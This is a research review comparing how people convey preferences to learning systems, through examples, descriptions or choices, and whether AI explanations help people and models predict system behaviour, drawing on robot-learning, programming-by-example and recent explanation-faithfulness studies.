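The informed prior and the sentence each significantly improved the learned objective, by about the same amount when used alone. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also significantly reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer and understand. The informed prior had no significant effect on any of these, which makes sense because participants couldn't see it.

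People tended to rank the versions with the sentence higher, but the differences were not significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest preference.

These results show what the method can do when the robot knows exactly where its knowledge is weak. The researchers based both the informed prior and the sentence on the true grouping of features, so neither could point to the wrong feature. They also simulated the poor demonstrations, told participants the four goals of the task and scored the robot against a fixed objective. The study therefore doesn't show how well the robot would learn what participants themselves wanted, or how much the benefit would shrink if the robot made mistakes in grouping the features itself.

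The results support asking people for choices instead of more demonstrations. Participants who saw the sentence reported much less physical effort (3.8 out of 100) than participants in the earlier study who guided the arm after hearing a similar sentence (31.7). Their overall workload was also lower, but not significantly, and the comparison is between two separate groups of people.

### When the focus is too narrow

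The simulations in the same paper show a weakness. When one feature was underspecified, robots that combined the informed prior with the sentence learned quickly at first, but their performance then peaked and declined. When two were underspecified, the sentence made little difference. Robots that used the sentence with the standard prior eventually levelled off below those that used no sentence.

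Answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If a series of answers raises the weight for distance from the person to 0.9, the weight for distance from the laptop can't be more than about 0.44. The robot then treats the person as at least twice as important as the laptop, although nobody has compared the two. More answers of the same kind can't correct this, because the model multiplies the laptop's part of each comparison by zero.

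The human study didn't show this decline, and the sentence helped even with the standard starting belief. The study may have ended too early to show a decline, since participants answered only ten questions per task. The simulated users were also unrealistically good at weighing every feature without a sentence to guide them. Real people find that harder, so they may gain more from being told which features to look at.

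Still, two participants described the same difficulty. One wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features. The way the robot chooses its questions may have contributed. If the robot assumes people will ignore the other features, it has no reason to keep those features equal in the two movements. The person may then see one movement that is better on the named feature but obviously worse on something else they care about.

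Adding Habibian and colleagues' approach could make these early questions easier, because it favours movements that agree on what the robot has already learned. Later questions would instead need to make the person trade one feature off against another. Merker and colleagues propose widening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

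The scheduling assistant would face the same problem. A user who follows H4 would say they prefer small meetings if asked to think only about size, and early ones if asked to think only about time. Both answers would also fit someone who declines every meeting that is late or large. To tell which rule the user follows, the assistant has to show them a small evening meeting and ask them to consider everything about it.

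## Do people answer more accurately about examples or about descriptions?

Few studies have asked people both kinds of question, and the two with the clearest results seem to contradict each other. In one, people were right 88.5% of the time about descriptions and 64.1% about concrete cases. In the other, an AI learned more about people from their choices in concrete cases than from what they wrote about themselves. How people had to reply in each study helps reconcile the results.

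### Choosing an output or correcting a program

The earliest of these comparisons used FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files. A user highlights a few pieces of text, such as authors' names in a bibliography, and FlashProg searches for programs that would extract the rest. As many as 10³⁰ programs may fit those examples. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, gave users two ways to find the right program.

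With Conversational Clarification, FlashProg runs its top-ranked program and up to ten variations on the user's file. At the first place where two of them differ, it presents a contrastive example by asking the user what to highlight. For instance, it might ask whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", and the user picks one of these or "nothing".

With Program Navigation, FlashProg displays its top-ranked program in English. In the bibliography task, the program stops at the "first occurrence of end of Camel Case in the second line". The user can click any part of the description to see up to five alternatives, and point at one to preview what it would highlight in the file.

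The 29 participants, most of whom could program, each worked through three files. They used one of these features for one file, the other for another, and only the basic highlighting tool for the third. Mayer and colleagues had picked 31 places in the files that needed particular attention, and counted errors there.

People made fewer errors with Conversational Clarification than with the basic tool (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with Program Navigation, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The two features didn't differ significantly, and neither changed how long people took.

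Participants more clearly preferred the questions to the English programs. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 and of the programs at 4.2. When each was available, 93% of people used the questions and 45% used the programs. Of the 13 people who used the programs, nine didn't report trying the alternatives. One participant found the program understandable but said "it was not clear how to modify" it.

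That makes it hard to attribute the drop in errors to the descriptions. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have caught more mistakes because they looked at FlashProg for longer when Program Navigation was on. Also, because of the previews, anyone who explored the alternatives saw examples as well as descriptions.

The preference for questions doesn't show that people prefer examples, either. Conversational Clarification asks the user something, while Program Navigation leaves the user to notice a problem and look for its cause. People might have liked FlashProg's questions just as much if they had been in words, such as "Should an author's name include all the initials?"

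### Correcting code or supplying an example

*Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) compared ways for people to respond to a proposed program. In the study, 32 developers were shown a candidate program in Scala, a language three quarters of them had never used. One group could reject it only by supplying a new input with the correct output. Another could only mark parts of the code to keep or remove, and a third could do both. Marking code is a way of commenting on a rule directly, although code isn't a verbal description.

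Suppose the task is to find the most common pair of letters in a string, but the candidate program contains the step "min" and so returns whichever pair comes first in the alphabet. A developer who can mark the code can remove "min", while one who can only give examples has to invent a string whose most common pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy", and give the answer "zz".

The developers tried up to three tasks each: making a histogram, counting lines that contain text and finding the most frequent word. The times and numbers of rounds in this table are the lowest and highest medians across the three tasks.

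| Feedback allowed | Seconds per round | Rounds | Sessions ending in a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 | 2–4 | 28 of 33 |
| Marks on code only | 50–61 | 8–15 | 18 of 27 |
| Both | 54–96 | 7.5–8 | 24 of 32 |

Marking code was faster per round but took more rounds, and the total time didn't differ significantly. Among developers who accepted a program, those who could only mark code had a correct one less often on all three tasks (78%, 57% and 87%) than those who gave examples (100%, 73% and 90%). With so few sessions, chance could explain this difference.

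If the difference is real, the slower kind of feedback, giving examples, was also the more accurate. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to a display that showed what each step of the program did to the examples. Developers who had supplied more examples would have had more of these results to check. Building an example may also have made them think about what the program should do, whereas someone can mark a step as wrong without checking the rest of the program.

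Unlike marks on code, examples can't rule out a step that never changes the output. On the first two tasks, 18 of the 19 correct programs from the examples group contained useless steps or otherwise differed from the intended code. One developer complained, "I couldn't get rid of these nonsense functions". Such steps hardly matter to someone who only wants the right output, but they do matter to a programmer who has to maintain the code.

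The developers had to come up with their own examples, which is harder than judging a contrastive example that the learner has already found. The study is therefore better evidence about what people can tell a learner than about what the learner should show them.

### The Socrates study

Barnaby and colleagues reported the largest advantage for descriptions. They recruited 18 computer science students who could program but hadn't used any of the tools. Each student worked in three of four areas, and in each area did one task with Socrates and one with an older tool. Socrates asked its multiple-choice questions, while the older tools, SampleSy and SmartLabel, asked for the correct output on a concrete input. Before each task, students read a short description of what the program should do and saw an example, so they were answering questions about a goal they had been given.

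| Area | Choosing a described behaviour | Producing the output for a case |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping tables | 93.8% correct | 86.7% correct |
| Reorganising JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching photos | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00004). People also answered Socrates's questions faster, in 48 seconds on average compared with 56, but the time difference was significant only for tables.

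A gap this large could matter a lot to a learner. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds would yield one bit if people never made mistakes, but it yields 0.49 bits at 88.5% accuracy and only 0.06 at 64.1%. Errors also add up over several questions. If mistakes were independent, people would get four questions in a row right 61% of the time at the higher accuracy and 17% at the lower. Real users of Socrates, unlike its simulated ones, would therefore sometimes end up with the wrong program.

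These calculations probably exaggerate the harm from mistakes in the concrete cases, because the students weren't answering yes-or-no questions about them. When someone miscounts while filling in a table, the result may not match the output of any candidate program, so the learner can tell that something is wrong and ask again. The learner can't detect a wrong "yes" this way, because it looks the same as a right one.

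### What the students got wrong

The students chose their replies to descriptions but had to produce their replies to cases, which could explain some or all of the gap.

Many of the errors that Barnaby and colleagues describe come from producing the output. In one task, students had to count the messages each address had sent and received, and one student entered 2 instead of 3. This student may have understood the program perfectly and would probably have chosen the right table if the tool had shown several.

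Another error may have come from unclear instructions. The task was to match the name of each object in a file to its ID, and one object had no ID. The intended program listed that object's name with an empty value, while the student left the object out. The instructions that Barnaby and colleagues print don't mention missing IDs, so either answer seems reasonable. A multiple-choice question offering both could have shown the student that there was a decision to make, but so could a tool that displayed two finished outputs, one with the object and one without it.

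Exams provide better evidence about the effect of choosing, because examiners can ask the same question in two formats. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, randomly assigned medical students to answer questions by choosing from a list or by typing a few words. The typed versions were generally harder and took substantially longer. They analysed only 71 of the original 100 questions, because physicians excluded those that became ambiguous without the list. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers until a list of five lab tests shows that the examiner wants a lab test.

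The effect can be large. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, more medical students were right when they chose from a list than when they typed an answer, on all 15 questions. On one question about a blood sample, 141 students typed the right answer and another 113 got it only when they had the list. *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions* reports that on a 2025 pathology exam, 91.6% of candidates picked the right diagnosis from a list and 73.5% typed it in answer to a similar question. That gap of 18 percentage points is not far from the 24-point gap in the Socrates study.

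Still, exams differ from these tasks because medical students have to remember a diagnosis, and seeing its name can help them do that. The students using SampleSy had all the information in front of them and had to work out the output and enter it correctly.

Lucky guesses can't explain the whole gap. If people guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have to know about 85% of the answers to get 88.5% right. With three options, they would have to know about 83%. Both figures are well above 64.1%.

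The effort of entering an answer doesn't fit the pattern across the four areas either. Typing a whole table is more work than clicking on objects in a photo, yet the gap was only 7 points for tables and over 30 for photos. In the photo tasks, people often had trouble seeing what was there. In one case, a bicycle in the background was out of focus and partly hidden. One student selected nothing in the picture, and another selected the wrong objects. The software had also failed to detect two other bicycles, so even a careful student had to work with incomplete labels.

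Offering finished answers wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because people would still have to find the bicycle to tell which answer was right. A description avoids the problem by stating where the bicycle is. So even if people responded to both examples and descriptions by choosing an answer, descriptions would probably keep some of their advantage for complicated images, though they may keep little or none for small tables. Each area involved only about 13 or 14 students, so the differences between areas are less certain than the overall result.

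### When everyone can write freely

Li and colleagues let people reply freely, whether they were given made-up cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions. They gave 388 people up to five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

Some people answered questions that GPT-4 wrote, and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences without being asked any questions. In the article task, two more groups judged real articles that the researchers had selected at random or for variety. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. The main score measured how much the information from each person raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to that person's judgments of the new cases, with more credit for improving quickly.

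The results depended on the subject:

- **Articles:** All three kinds of question significantly improved GPT-4's predictions. They also beat judging real articles, and open questions did especially well.
- **Stealing bread:** All three kinds of question helped, but there were too few participants to tell whether they worked better than a written paragraph.
- **Email addresses:** Only the made-up cases significantly improved on having no information. The written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse, though this could be due to chance.

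Yes-or-no questions did better on average than written paragraphs in all three areas. People also generally found judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. But the significant results Li and colleagues report are comparisons with the simpler methods, so they don't show whether cases or questions in words work better. Ranking the methods is especially difficult for email, where each group had only 19 to 26 people.

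People writing a rule can forget cases that they would recognize in an example. One participant in the email task wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu", most likely because they had forgotten about universities until they saw the address.

A verbal description could have done that too. If GPT-4 had asked, "Should addresses ending in .edu count?", the person would probably have said yes. The example may have helped simply because it mentioned .edu. If so, it wouldn't matter whether the question gave a complete address or described the class.

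Free replies also let people answer a question about a case by stating a rule. In response to a question from GPT-4 about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant said they probably wouldn't object if the aim was to feed the family, but would if it was to get back at the corporation. That reply gave both a judgment and the reason for it. Pressing "yes" or "no" would have conveyed much less, so the success of the made-up cases may not carry over to systems with simple buttons.

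These results also shouldn't be read as a test of contrastive examples because GPT-4 didn't keep a set of candidate hypotheses or check that two of them predicted different answers. The researchers told it to write informative cases that were easy to answer. Cases chosen by information gain might have worked better. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably ask better questions and make more use of the answers.

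### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found a small advantage for letting people make choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment and a chance at a larger one. After 13 choices, each person wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and their pay could depend on what the AI did. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

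Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and measured how often it predicted the new choices.

| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

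The three-point advantage of choices over people's own instructions is statistically solid, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Choices are attractive in practice because they take little effort. Two were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory.

The instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices themselves, so what people want from a lottery can be put into words, but people had trouble finding the right ones. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and more often used words like "highest" and "chance", while the AI's more often mentioned expected value. GPT-5.4 produced similar overall results but was worse at writing the instructions. Its accuracy was 71% with its own instructions, no better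 than with people's, and rose to 74% with Claude's.

Choices had the greatest advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences were hard to state. In some sets of questions, under standard economic theory, someone who prefers the safer option in one pair should also prefer it in another. Both methods did worse the more often a person departed from this pattern, but the written instructions declined more. For people who never departed from it, the two methods did not differ significantly.

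Which method worked better also varied from person to person. The choices led to better predictions for 46% of participants, the written instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which information an AI should use, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance. A designer therefore can't rely on users to know whether answering questions or writing instructions will work better for them.

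An AI given both a person's instructions and their earlier choices has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In about a quarter of cases, Claude predicted one choice from the instructions and another from the earlier choices. When given both in these cases, it followed the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time in its own conflicting cases. Two assistants could therefore learn different things from the same user's instructions and choices.

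This experiment tests what people can tell an AI, so it gives no direct evidence of how well they can judge what an AI shows them. The researchers fixed the lottery pairs in advance, and neither version of the AI showed people what it had inferred. Ellis and Huang didn't ask participants to check the AI-written instructions either. Asking them to would be a good test of verbal descriptions, because people may recognise an accurate account of their preferences even if they couldn't have written it.

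### Separating the question from the reply

Ellis and Huang found that people did better when choosing between concrete cases than when writing a description. Barnaby and colleagues found that people did better when choosing between descriptions than when producing the output for a concrete case. The first result favors examples and the second favors descriptions, but in both studies people did better when they could choose.

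That agreement has limits. In Peleg and colleagues' study, developers who only had to mark parts of a program got fewer correct results than those who produced whole examples. People can also find choosing easy and still poorly understand what they are accepting. The choices can also omit the right answer if the learner hasn't thought of it, as with Alice's photo and the option "none of the above".

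When the reply format is the same, there is only weak evidence that people answer more accurately about either examples or descriptions. In the FlashProg study, people chose from offered replies with both features, and there was no significant difference in errors. In Li and colleagues' study, people replied freely to all of GPT-4's questions, and different kinds of question did well for different topics. The most plausible remaining difference is that descriptions help when an example is hard to inspect, as the photo tasks suggest. A short description of a scene is easier to take in than a crowded picture, but a description has no obvious advantage over a table with four rows.

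The students in the APEL study, who were right 72% of the time, also chose between outputs for concrete cases. But comparing their accuracy with the 88.5% for Socrates would be unfair, because the students had never used SQL, while everyone in the Socrates study could program.

A better experiment would vary the channel and the reply separately. Consider the program that counts messages for each address, and suppose the candidates disagree about addresses that received messages but sent none. Each participant would answer in one of four ways:

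| What the person sees | Choosing a reply | Producing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| A table of messages | Pick the right output from two finished tables, with or without the address | Fill in the output table |
| A description of the situation | Pick "list the address with a zero" or "leave it out" | Write what should happen to the address |

The two finished tables have to represent the same candidate programs as the two sentences. Otherwise, one question could be easier because its options differ more. Both versions also need the same "neither" option, and the software should ask the question in every condition so that nobody has to notice a problem first, as people did with FlashProg's programs. Researchers could test the idea about inspection by repeating the experiment with small tables, large tables and photos. If reading the case is the main difficulty, the advantage of descriptions should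 grow as cases become harder to inspect, even among people who reply by choosing an option.

The experiment would need to be much larger than most experiments so far. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% with the usual 80% statistical power takes about 200 independent answers in each condition, and more if the same people answer several questions. FlashProg's 29 participants were too few to rule out a useful difference between its features.

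Researchers would also need to decide what counts as a correct answer. Giving everyone an assigned goal, as Barnaby and colleagues did, makes mistakes easy to score but doesn't test whether people can express their own wishes. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes a way to test this. 37 people with no programming experience each sorted 100 YouTube comments into ones to keep and ones to remove before teaching software to filter comments. The researchers asked them to be consistent and to revise earlier decisions if their criteria changed. The researchers could then compare each person's filter with their own judgments.

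But scoring answers against judgments of cases may favour examples, because the test resembles the training. Both Li and colleagues and Ellis and Huang scored their methods this way. If someone writes that addresses must end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepts one ending in ".edu", this scoring counts the rule as the mistake. The rule probably is the mistake here, but someone can also state a rule they mean and then carelessly accept an address that breaks it. The researchers could find out which happened by showing people their rule beside the case that breaks it and asking which they want to change.

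## Which explanations help people predict what the system will do next?

A user can answer every question accurately and still not know what the system has learned from the answers. Tests of simulatability check this by asking people to predict outputs for new inputs:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that explain one decision at a time, so it applies mostly to counterfactual explanations and verbal descriptions, and only indirectly to contrastive examples.

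### Why the baseline and the test cases matter

Suppose the scheduling assistant follows H3 and declines every meeting from one department, but its user wrongly believes it follows H1 and declines late meetings. The two rules agree on four of the eight kinds of meeting, so the user would predict half of the assistant's decisions correctly without any explanation. The assistant then explains that it goes by the department, and the user predicts all eight correctly. A study that measured accuracy only after the explanation would report 100% and attribute all of it to the explanation.

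The result also depends on which meetings the researchers use:

| Meetings in the test | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Only those where H1 and H3 agree | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Only those where H1 and H3 differ | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The explanation is the same in every row, but it looks worthless if the test contains only late meetings from the department and early meetings from elsewhere, because the user already predicts those meetings correctly from a mistaken theory.

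Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to avoid several such problems. They tested people on cases that hadn't been explained, because many explanations include the system's output. Their baseline was people's accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations. They also chose the test cases so that the system was right on half of them. Otherwise, someone who knew the right answers could predict 90% of the outputs of a 90% accurate system without understanding how it worked. People had to make a prediction for every case, so an explanation that applied to only a few cases couldn't get a high score based on those cases alone.

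Thirty-two students gave 2,166 responses in tests of two systems. One system classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some tests used new cases, and others used edited versions of cases the students could see.

Of the five kinds of explanation, only two produced a clear gain in any test. LIME, which lists the features behind a decision with a weight for each, improved people's accuracy by 11 points on the income records but only 1 point on the reviews. Showing a similar case from the system's memory added nearly 10 points when people predicted the outputs for edited cases, but did not help with new ones. Even these gains are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and about one would normally reach significance by chance if none of the explanations worked.

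Their version of a counterfactual explanation showed a series of edits that led to a different output. It added 2.5 points on edited cases, with a margin of error of nearly 12 points either way, and nothing on fresh cases. One example suggests that it may not have helped because knowing that one set of edits reverses a decision doesn't tell people whether another set will. The system rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation showed that changing "bittersweet" to "sappy" and replacing two other words would make the rating negative. The students then had to predict the rating after a different set of edits, which included changing "bittersweet" to "teary".

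Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right. Ratings and accuracy also diverged in Celar and Byrne's later experiment.

A year later, *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in software that advised people on managing diabetes. The rules stated where the system's advice would change, and the examples described past situations in which the advice had turned out to be right or wrong. The rules helped people identify which factor had decided a piece of advice, but neither the rules nor the examples helped them predict what the system would advise. Knowing the deciding factor may not help with prediction because the next piece of advice may depend on a different one. The study did not test contrastive examples, since its examples were not chosen to separate rival hypotheses.

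### Predicting house prices

More recent evidence on counterfactuals comes from Röber and colleagues, whose 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI. Each participant received no explanation, scores for how much each feature mattered, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the AI's estimate to fall by €50,000. The experiment had three stages:

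| Stage | What people did | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | Estimated the true price after seeing the AI's estimate and any explanation | Smaller errors with intervals (p < 0.05), but no significant difference with points (p = 0.079) or feature scores (p = 0.163) |
| 20 houses | Estimated both the true price and the AI's estimate from the details of the house | No significant differences |
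| 30 houses | Chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own | Chose the AI more often with intervals (p < 0.01) when they could see every detail of the house |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although they conclude that intervals are superior. On the study's standardised scale, intervals reduced errors by 0.164 and points reduced them by 0.123. Only one of these reductions was statistically significant, but the other narrowly missed the usual threshold, so this doesn't show that intervals work better than points.

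The first stage also doesn't test simulatability, because people could see the AI's estimate and had to decide how much to trust and adjust it. They had to predict the AI's behaviour only in the second stage, and none of the explanations helped them do that.

The people in the control group had already seen 20 of the AI's estimates, and in the second stage they learned the AI's actual estimate after each attempt. These examples may have taught them most of what the explanations could have. The counterfactuals also kept the postcode, energy efficiency and monument status of each house fixed, so they couldn't reveal how the AI used those features.

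The third stage is more worrying because people who saw intervals relied on the AI more, although they were no better at predicting it. Relying on it more probably helped them in this study, because people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the AI's accuracy was the same throughout, so the study can't show whether people would have relied on an inaccurate AI just as readily. Someone who relies on a system more but can't predict it any better is no better prepared to notice when to overrule it.

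### From eagles to penguins

A language model's verbal explanation of an answer often implies how it would answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. Papers on this subject call the penguin question a "counterfactual", but it tests the explanation and is not itself a counterfactual explanation.

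In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues measured the *generality* of explanations, which is how far they let readers predict answers to other questions, and their *precision*, which is how often those predictions are right. Readers could also say that an explanation didn't settle a question. Explanations from GPT-4 and other models had low precision, both for multi-step factual questions and for judging responses. More plausible explanations were not more precise, so training a model to give explanations that people approve of may not make the model easier to predict.

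But this test had no condition without explanations. Readers might have predicted even fewer answers correctly without them, in which case an imprecise explanation would still have helped.

### Four results from 2026

Four papers from 2026 include that comparison, and their results range from large gains to none.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People and other language models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

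In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and others. The models made a yes-or-no decision about each, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted what the original model would decide about a similar description. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar descriptions from seven datasets, including one of moral dilemmas.

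*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from software that changed parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer, then put the results into a sentence.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in models' replies to real users. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model gave the wrong range in only one of 30. Other models had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour.

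| Paper | Models giving explanations | New cases | Who predicted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B | Altered versions of the question | 28 people (GPT-4's explanations only) | 2 points |
| Same paper | Same three models | Same kinds of alteration | Two language models | About 15 points for the stronger, 30 for the weaker |
| Mayne and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Similar real records | Five language models | 3.8–10.8 points |
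| Hong and Roth, June | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Another question about the same passage | GPT-5 mini | 18–24 points for step-by-step reasoning, 3–4.5 for reasons given afterwards |
| Karvonen and colleagues, August | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 397B | Edits to a real conversation | Five language models | None before extra training |

### People became surer but hardly more accurate

Only the January paper tested people. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate could leave them worse off, because they may stop checking.

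The accuracy of people's predictions depended far more on the kind of follow-up question than on the explanation. Without an explanation, people were right 82% of the time when the new question replaced a word like "all" with "some", and 36% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the original. Explanations changed accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction for each kind of question. They helped most when the new question added relevant facts, and barely helped with questions that language models had written.

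The participants' comments help explain this. People did well when an explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. One participant worked out how the model would answer a question about whether lunch was guaranteed from an explanation about programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils. Explanations could also distract people. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected the model to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth report that this participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

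The language models in the same study gained far more from explanations than the people did. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess while people always had to answer. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is below chance and suggests that declining counted as a mistake. An explanation could then raise the score just by making the model more willing to guess. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring a prediction every time.

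The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match 50% of the time. An explanation that improves language models' predictions is therefore only weak evidence that it would improve people's, and the other three papers have only this kind of evidence.

### Clever predictors have less to learn

In the studies of language models, weaker predictors usually gained more. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%.

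To allow for this, they also report the gain as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations from Gemma 3 4B raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, closing about 37% of the gap to a perfect score. This share, called the normalised gain, was the highest of the 18 models, and the lowest was 11%. A perfect score is often impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even someone who knew Qwen3 32B's most common answer to every question could have reached only 78%.

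People don't fit this pattern. In the January study, their baseline was 61%, so they had as much room to improve as the weaker models in Mayne and colleagues' study, but they gained only two points. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it would still be a mistake to assume that people respond to explanations as weak language models do.

Explanations may also correct predictors' habits that people don't share. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a change in 17–39% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, depending on the model. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. Many of Hong and Roth's participants instead started by assuming that the model would give the same answer again.

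### What the explanation has to explain

Mayne and colleagues got their positive results on decisions that are easy to put into words. Each description had a few named features, and most tests changed no more than two of them. If a model explains that it expects an employee to leave because they are new and poorly paid, another model can easily work out how a higher salary might change that prediction. The gains shrank when more features changed. They also varied by subject, from a normalised gain of 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the dilemmas made predictions significantly worse.

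Explanations from frontier models could fail badly too. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. Some of them would probably have been wrong without it, so the explanation did not necessarily cause the error each time.

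The scheduling assistant's rules depend on a few features with ordinary names, so they resemble the employee records more than the moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore the most encouraging evidence for an assistant that explains itself in words. They also found that frontier models' explanations were more useful when the model reported high confidence. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 added 17 points at high confidence and 9 at medium. An assistant could warn the user to rely less on an explanation when the assistant is less confident.

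Karvonen and colleagues chose a much harder problem. They were looking for unexpected behaviour, so a sensible-sounding reason was less likely to be right. Their test cases added to the difficulty, because an AI investigator had chosen edits to each conversation that it thought might change the behaviour. The researchers kept edits that changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, along with others that changed it by no more than 15. Since even the edits with little effect were plausible, a useful explanation had to distinguish the real cause from other good guesses, and a model's usual account of itself did not help with this.

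Mayne and colleagues took their test cases from existing records without checking whether the cases would separate a true explanation from a merely plausible one. Their cases are more typical of ordinary use, while Karvonen and colleagues' cases are better at exposing explanations that only sound right. A user whose assistant has learned a strange rule would be closer to the situation tested by Karvonen and colleagues. They suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results.

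### Does the model know something about itself?

An explanation can help someone predict a model without containing any information specific to that model, perhaps just by reminding the reader which facts usually matter. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain in prediction fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was smaller for the other families, so roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained.

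The small advantage for a model's own explanations was statistically significant in every model family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test, where they trained two models to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

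Even if the private knowledge is real, most of the benefit in these tests comes from reasons that many models would give. An assistant's explanation could therefore be useful when the assistant has learned a sensible rule but not when it has learned an odd one.

The June paper found a similar pattern. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18. Much of that reasoning was information about the passage that any of the models might have used.

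### Longer reasoning and smoother sentences

Findings conflict on whether a model's full reasoning or a shorter explanation is more useful for predicting what the model will do. In January, Hong and Roth found almost no difference, but in June they found that step-by-step reasoning helped far more than reasons given after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' explanations to the user helped more than their private reasoning. The important features may have been harder to find in the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, than in the explanations, which averaged 135.

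The June result may overstate the value of step-by-step reasoning. According to the paper, each model explained only its answer to the first question. But in both examples the paper prints, the reasoning seems to address the second question, whose answer GPT-5 mini had to predict. One second question is about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. If this happened often, the reasoning was revealing answers to GPT-5 mini. Hase and Bansal kept explained cases and test cases apart to prevent this.

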